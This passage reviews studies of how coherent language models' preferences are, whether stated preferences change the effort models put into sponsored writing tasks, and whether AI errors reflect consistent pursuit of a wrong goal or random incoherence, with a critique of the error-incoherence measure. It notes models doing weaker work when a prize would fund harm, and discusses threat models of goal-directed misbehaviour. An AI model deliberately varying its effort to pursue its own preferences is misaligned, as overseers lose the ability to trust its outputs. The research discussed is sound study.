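Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, thought that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices was too easy a test. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement. The percentages show how often the results met this standard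 across all seven versions:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 configurations tested was 59.5%. When the models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they could tell which was better. Their other choices didn't always reflect this.

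The test is strict, because losing one extra comparison out of 20 is enough to fail. The models' win rates mostly rose with the quality of the version. Opus 4.6 also wrote the versions, which may have helped its score. But the failures were spread unevenly, which we might not expect if they were only noise. Models with reasoning on averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the writing they learned from. Similarly, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, think language models can look irrational because people judge them by standards that differ from their training goals.

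### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a stable ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

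Other language models judged pairs of these pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for. They preferred the piece written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the offer made no clear difference. The models that wrote the pieces could do better work. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

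A maximiser who didn't believe in the sponsor would also ignore the offer, so this doesn't prove that the models lack goals. The models did react when the prize would have funded something harmful, and their work then won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that had no sponsor. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" rather than a "skilled" writer or translator helped, with a win rate of 61.2%. The models responded more to being told what kind of writer they were than to being offered what they had said they preferred. Leibo and colleagues' theory would predict this, but it treats people as resembling language models, so finding the pattern in language models does little to support the theory for people.

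### Wrong goals and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model's failures look like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal or like incoherence. They divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two autopilots are each meant to stop a ship at a berth. The first always stops three metres too far along, so its average squared error is 9, all of it bias. The second stops three metres too far half the time and three metres short the other half, so its average squared error is also 9, but all of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first autopilot and 1 for the second.

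Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using similar measures for exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. The difficulty of those questions doesn't fully explain this, because among answers to the same exam question, the longer-than-usual ones were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate. However, giving models a larger budget for reasoning made their errors somewhat less incoherent, which is consistent with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually helped.

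Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent than smaller models and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This conclusion goes further than the measurements support, because error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance. If a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, its error-incoherence is 40%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 scores 67%, though both its bias and its variance are lower. Giving the same wrong answer to an exam question every time also doesn't show that a model has a goal, since it may just have learned something false.

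The distinction is still useful to anyone who relies on such a system. If an autopilot is erratic and its errors are independent, a port can run its calculation ten times and use the average, which cuts the variance to a tenth. Averaging does not help if the autopilot steers for the wrong berth every time.
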